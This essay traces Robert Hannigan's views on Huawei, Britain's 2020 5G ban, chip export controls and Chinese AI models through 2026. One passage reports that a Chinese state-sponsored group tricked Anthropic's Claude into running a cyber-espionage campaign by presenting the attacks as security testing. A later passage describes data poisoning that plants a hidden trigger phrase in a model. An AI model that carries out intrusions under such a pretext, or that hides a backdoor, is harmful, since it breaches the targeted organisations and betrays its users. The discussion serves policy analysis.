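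Progress across the whole industry is harder to establish. In April 2026 the telecoms regulator Ofcom told a member of the public, in its reply *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it held no list of breaches by the big four networks. Ofcom monitors progress, but the government department decides whether operators have complied. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reported that replacement had taken longer than expected and cited a median 5G download speed of about 115 megabits per second in London, against 185 in Glasgow. But the analyst who blamed Huawei's removal for London's slower speeds runs a company that installs signal boosters, and the city's dense buildings and crowded networks also slow connections.

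### Inspection and the ally's leverage

No public statement by Hannigan on the July ban or on chip controls has come to light. The ban did not contradict his 2019 claim that the NCSC had never found malicious Chinese state activity through Huawei, because the agency changed its advice for a different reason. In *The Security of 5G* (2020), the House of Commons Defence Committee accepted that the risk had been manageable until the American sanctions. It also warned against "ill-informed anti-China hysteria", which was close to Hannigan's language on the BBC. But the committee thought Huawei was strongly linked to the Chinese state, and that ministers should have started removing it earlier for the sake of Britain's alliances.

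The ban weakened the grounds for Hannigan's confidence in inspection. Britain had spent ten years learning how Huawei made its products, and much of that knowledge would become less useful once Huawei had to use different chips and tools. Hannigan had treated the inspectors' experience as a reason to keep buying, but its value depended on the supply chain behind the equipment. His limits on where equipment could go held up better, because they would contain the damage from a bad product whoever had made its chips.

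Hannigan had also warned of "potential leverage", but in 2020 it was the United States, Britain's closest ally, that used its leverage over supply. Labour asked Dowden whether the United States was leading British security policy. LBC's *Change of US president will not see Huawei ban reversed* (2020) reported that Ciaran Martin, who had just left the NCSC, told MPs that Britain had to be "mindful" of America's power over the technology available to other countries. The House of Commons Defence Committee found that China had also applied pressure, with covert and overt threats to keep Huawei in the network and a later threat to pull out of British infrastructure such as nuclear power.

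Having several suppliers helped Britain, because it could turn to Ericsson and Nokia when it lost Huawei. Having several suppliers offers less protection against US export controls, since Ericsson and Nokia presumably depend on American chip technology as well.

Britain now has less of the diversity Hannigan wanted. The government told the Defence Committee in December 2020 that greater reliance on Ericsson and Nokia was unsatisfactory, and it committed an initial £250 million to bringing in alternatives. By the time VodafoneThree, the merged operator, awarded its £2 billion network contracts, no British rollout plan included Samsung and the country was becoming a "de facto Ericsson/Nokia duopoly", in the words of TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree’s £2bn UK network refresh*. McCall says both companies have greatly improved since replacing Huawei at BT, but that wouldn't help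 much if one of them failed.

The export control may also have strengthened the Chinese ambitions it was meant to hold back. Chatham House's *The UK’s Huawei Decision* (2020) argued that Western restrictions might slow China but would make it more determined to become self-sufficient. Beijing had recently launched a second state semiconductor fund, worth $29 billion.

### Was the technical reason a convenient one?

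Many observers thought the ban was really about politics. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, opened his account with "Score one for the Trump administration" and discussed the decision in the context of American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. *National resilience* (Redwood, 2020), a Conservative politician's blog post, called the American rule the "immediate trigger" but said disputes over Hong Kong, China's minorities and the South China Sea had also influenced the decision. Huawei said the ban was "about US trade policy and not security", according to TechHQ's *Huawei to be stripped from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

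On this reading, political trust had always mattered most. The January policy gives this view some support, because the high-risk label rested partly on what Beijing could order Huawei to do. The trade press article *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* described the new reasoning as plausible but argued that it implied the earlier position had "flimsy foundations".

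Still, there are good reasons to think the technical case was genuine. The NCSC had warned in January that further sanctions could change its assessment, so it did not invent the problem in July. American pressure was already intense in January and had not produced a ban. A government acting purely on distrust would probably not have let Huawei keep supplying fibre equipment or left it in 3G and 4G networks. One MP raised this inconsistency with Dowden.

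The sanctions explain the ban on new purchases well, but they are a much weaker reason for removing equipment already in place. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security, told the New Statesman that the evaluation centre had already vetted this equipment, although he accepted that replacing worn-out parts would be a problem. The NCSC was willing to keep managing the risk from existing 5G equipment. It had also considered removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks, and judged that far riskier than leaving it there. The government's plan was milder, covering only 5G and allowing seven years. Dowden told MPs that the government had set a timetable because they had "sought a commitment" to remove Huawei from 5G altogether.

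## 2021 to 2026: AI, supply chains and cooperation with China

After Britain decided in 2020 to ban Huawei from its 5G networks, Hannigan talked about China less often. He kept speaking at security conferences, but usually about ransomware, suppliers and the safety of AI, and he mentioned China in passing. Meanwhile, the debate over Chinese technology was moving from telecoms equipment to AI models, where his 2019 advice is harder to apply.

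### AI in cyber attacks, as he saw it in 2021

At the end of March 2021 Hannigan spoke about the myths and buzzwords around AI at LORCA Live, an online conference. Seven Hills' *LORCA Live cyber conference returns for 2021 edition* lists the speakers. Hannigan chaired the advisory board of LORCA, the London Office for Rapid Cybersecurity Advancement, a government-backed programme for security start-ups.

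Hannigan said he had read "lots and lots of scare stories" about criminals and terrorists using AI but had seen "virtually no evidence" of it, Hellard reported in *AI is too risky for hackers, says former GCHQ boss*. He thought people were confusing AI with automation. Hackers were using automated tools to scan for weak computers on a large scale, but he reserved the term AI for "machines that act intelligently on data". He made an exception for fraud, where criminals were already using deepfake recordings, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

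His example was the SolarWinds hack, which had come to light the previous December. Hackers had reached many organisations through a software update from one supplier. Hannigan said the attack looked "hand-curated", and that using AI for such work would probably have made the attackers more likely to be noticed. But he expected hackers to start using AI in the near future.

This description was reasonable in early 2021 but is now out of date. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers tricked the model by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. It did most of the work, and people intervened only for a few decisions. A year later the prime minister,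 Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on Britain's benefits system, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026).

The Anthropic case undermines what Hannigan said in 2021 but fits his 2019 argument about Huawei, that Chinese state hackers did not need Chinese companies' equipment to get into Western networks. In 2025 they used an American company's AI, and a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them.

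The other half of the LORCA talk has lasted better. Hannigan was worried about the security of AI itself, especially data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from so that it makes mistakes. He mentioned research on tricking a machine into misdiagnosing chest X-rays, and pointed out that carelessly labelled data could do similar harm without any attacker.

### "Not core intelligence work"

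Hannigan's fullest remarks on China in these years came in an interview about terrorism with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, in the second half of 2022. He said China was still a bigger problem than Russia, as he had told the Lords in 2018. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but he thought it "a much easier challenge". He saw opportunity in China as well as "a lot of threat", and thought the heads of the FBI and MI5 had been right to warn about China that summer.

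He now added that much of the strategy towards China lay outside the intelligence agencies' work because it was about industry, investment and regulation. Setting rules for China's technology companies, he said, was "not core intelligence work".

The remark is interesting because Hannigan had relied so heavily on the NCSC's inspectors during the Huawei dispute. He may just have been defending the agencies' budgets, since the question was about how to divide resources between China and terrorism. But the remark also follows from what happened in 2020. Engineers who inspect a product can't settle how much a country should pay to keep a rival supplier in business, and Hannigan had been complaining since 2018 that nobody in Whitehall was responsible for considering such questions together.

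### Riyadh, autumn 2025

The Cipher Brief's *Former GCHQ Chief* is an interview Hannigan gave at a cyber security forum in Riyadh in autumn 2025. Attackers had recently disrupted Jaguar Land Rover and the baggage-handling software used by several airports. Hannigan said companies and governments could no longer just secure their own perimeters, but also had to worry about "tens of thousands of suppliers and vendors".

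Hannigan was "really concerned that we don't repeat the mistakes of the past with AI". He meant that businesses had spent twenty or thirty years building a digital economy on software and hardware that nobody had designed to be secure. Regulators were now demanding security by design, but he expected the results to take years, and companies were already rushing AI into their products. He again named data poisoning as a big risk.

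The interviewer asked how countries with very different relationships to China could work together on cyber security. Without naming China, Hannigan said it was "not a great time for cooperation between states" and that this was a problem because no country could do cyber security alone. But he thought everyone had an interest in securing cyberspace, and said some of the security work on AI was already crossing borders. In 2018 he had wanted China to help write security standards and lead in applying them, but by 2025 he was hoping for cooperation in general and gave China no particular role.

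Hannigan himself mentioned China only when discussing Ukraine. Western technology companies had helped defend the country against Russian hackers, and the interviewer asked whether they would do so again. "I think we're all concerned about polarization," Hannigan replied, and about companies "being torn between East and West" and moving closer to China or Russia. He also said that cloud computing had "saved" Ukraine by letting it move its systems out of the country, beyond the reach of the war.

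Ukraine is good evidence for his view that relying on foreign technology can make a country safer. But Ukraine depended enormously on its suppliers, and this turned out well because they and their governments were on its side. Hannigan's worry about companies torn between sides implies that he knows this, but he did not say how a customer should prepare for a supplier that chooses the other side.

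The *Speeches* page of Robert Hannigan's website lists other recent talks, in Singapore in July 2025 and in London in December 2025 and April 2026, but gives only the events and their titles. Hannigan has made no known statement on DeepSeek, TikTok, open-weight models or AI chips, though he may have discussed them at one of these events.

### The 2018 forecast in 2026

Hannigan told the Lords in 2018 that China would become a world leader in AI by 2030 or sooner, and it already has. Chinese laboratories make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These models are some months behind the strongest American ones, which run only on their makers' servers, and the leading American laboratories have even better models that they have not released. China therefore still trails the United States, but Hannigan did not predict that it would overtake it.

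His wider claim, that China would lead in a great many technologies, has also held up. James Kynge, writing for Chatham House in December 2025, cited an Australian research institute's finding that China was ahead of the United States in cutting-edge research in 57 of 64 fields. A second study, of ten advanced industries, found China ahead of or near the world leaders in six. The second figure is probably the better guide, because research takes time to become products people buy.

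On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record covered their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

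Their remedy is closer to Hannigan's Huawei column than their tone suggests. They want to limit where foreign technology is used, by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to add another supplier by building up American open models. But they would choose what to restrict by nationality, which Hannigan had objected to.

### The shortage of chips

The forecast left out computing hardware, where China is weakest. AI laboratories need advanced chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

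China has plenty of electricity, so it could partly make up for weaker chips by running more of them. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing for the same energy. The estimate compares single sites, not whole countries, and leaves out the computing power that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but until recently Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a US licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule extends US controls to foreign companies that rent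 out American chips, as Washington had extended them in May 2020 to foreign factories that made Huawei's chips with American tools.

Supporters of the controls can cite the rule's possible effect on Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas computing. Models improve every few months, so that delay would turn a small gap into a large one. A laboratory with fewer chips can also test fewer ideas, so the disadvantage should grow over time.

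Critics reply that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Kynge accepts that American restrictions hampered Huawei, but argues that they haven't stopped China's rise as a technological power and have strengthened its drive to make everything at home. When Chinese companies can't rely on buying Nvidia's best chips, Chinese chip makers have a protected market. One of them, Cambricon, reported a fourteenfold jump in revenue in the third quarter of 2025. In December 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said that Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the news site TechNode. Running a finished model for customers is easier than training a new one, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", but he has a commercial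 interest in selling chips there.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. The controls have left Chinese laboratories short of computing power, which gives China more reason to end its dependence on foreign chips. It is hard to say how much the controls will have contributed to that effort, since Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry well before the strictest rules. As of late 2026, the controls seem to be preserving a lead in computing power. They have done little to limit the influence of Chinese AI abroad and may even have increased it, because a laboratory without enough chips to serve users worldwide has a good reason to let them download its model and run it on their own.

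### Hannigan's 2019 tests applied to a Chinese model

A British insurer that wants software to summarise customers' letters could subscribe to a Chinese chatbot that runs on servers in China, or download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Hannigan's tests for 5G were technical evidence, limits on where foreign technology is used, and more than one provider. Applying them to the insurer's choice is an inference from his telecoms argument, not his view.

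The two products differ most in how they handle data. With the chatbot, every letter goes to a company in China, which must assist Chinese state intelligence if asked. The insurer would be relying on the supplier's promise, which no inspection in Britain could check. With the downloaded model, the letters stay in the building, provided the insurer blocks the software from making outside connections.

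Inspection is less straightforward. The insurer can examine the chatbot only by asking it questions, and the company that runs it may change the model the next day. A downloaded model stays the same until the insurer replaces it, so the insurer can test the exact version it will use. Huawei's inspectors lacked that assurance, because they could never prove that the code they read was the code in use. However, the downloaded model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an engineer reads code.

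Data poisoning is therefore a serious worry even for the downloaded model. Someone could have trained it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a letter. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, and developers seldom publish all their training data. Britain also no longer has a specialist centre to help, since the Huawei evaluation centre has ceased operations, according to a Chatham House paper on Britain's policy towards China. The paper proposes a similar body to check digital components from several countries, which would be useful here if it could also learn to test models.

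Neither product can be trusted completely, so the risk depends largely on how it is used. A bad summary of a letter does limited harm if a member of staff also reads the letter. The same model would be far more dangerous if it approved claims or wrote code for the payment system. This resembles the distinction between core and edge, and it has the same difficulty that Australia raised about 5G. A coding tool that seems to be at the edge of the business can write code that ends up in the core.

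A downloaded model is also easier to replace than a hosted chatbot, which Beijing, Washington or the supplier could cut off overnight. Nobody can switch off a file the insurer already has, although improvements might stop. Changing to another model should be much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts. The House chairs' warning that removal would take years is more plausible for a company that has retrained a model on its own data and built dozens of products around it. The insurer can avoid most of that trouble by keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready.

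By these tests, the insurer should reject the hosted chatbot for customers' letters. It could reasonably accept the downloaded model for summaries if it blocks outside connections and has a person check the results, but it should keep the model away from payments.

The Chatham House paper's disagreement with this conclusion carries weight because the paper otherwise agrees with much of what Hannigan has argued. It expects Britain to need some Chinese technology to stay competitive, and it calls for experts to assess the risks of each system. But it says Britain should avoid Chinese involvement in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because whoever creates an AI system has "significant influence over the flow of information", especially once the economy and government depend on it. Unlike a phone mast, which carries other people's words, a language model generates its own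 text, and a slant in that text may be too slight for any one user to notice.

This is a gap in tests designed for telecoms. It matters a great deal for a service that teaches children history or briefs ministers, though little for an insurer's summaries. The paper applies the same argument to American models and favours Britain building its own with European and Indo-Pacific allies. It also opposes banning the general public from Chinese apps, partly on grounds of civil liberties.

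### What the serving chiefs say

Anne Keast-Butler, who now runs GCHQ, has described China much as Hannigan does. In a May 2024 speech, published as *CYBERUK 2024*, she called Russia and Iran immediate threats and China "the epoch-defining challenge". She also said Britain wanted to engage with China on subjects such as AI safety.

Two years later she sounded more urgent. In GCHQ's first annual lecture, on 27 May 2026, she called China "a tech superpower" and said there was "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" in technology and data. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) includes the full text. She spoke of a lead that Britain and its allies could still keep, whereas Hannigan had been telling people since 2018 to get used to Chinese leadership.

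Hannigan and Keast-Butler propose very similar responses. Keast-Butler said that some countries try to stay safe by keeping data at home and "shutting out foreign IT", and that this "doesn't work". She argued that technology did not have to be British, so long as the country carefully managed its supply chains, dependencies and data. Hannigan's Huawei column took a similar position. She also said that a country needs "assured access" to its own data, a condition on which Hannigan had been vaguer.

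Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, went further on cooperation at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. She said China still posed a security challenge for Britain, but she wanted the two countries to work together on AI. She argued that they could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting" even if they differed on other matters, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She did not announce an agreement or a timetable.

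She argued that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Hannigan had said the same of badly made internet devices when he asked China to help with security standards in 2018. Her proposals also resemble the small steps he preferred that year to a cyber arms-control treaty. A hotline is one of the smallest such steps, because neither government has to disclose anything until it uses it. Incident reporting requires more disclosure, because a government would have to admit that something had gone wrong and perhaps reveal what its laboratories can do. Hannigan had also seen secrecy as an obstacle to policing a treaty.

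Metreweli also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's paraphrase, to let independent testers examine their models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. This is especially true of open-weight models, a field in which China leads, because their makers cannot withdraw downloaded copies or make users install a fix.
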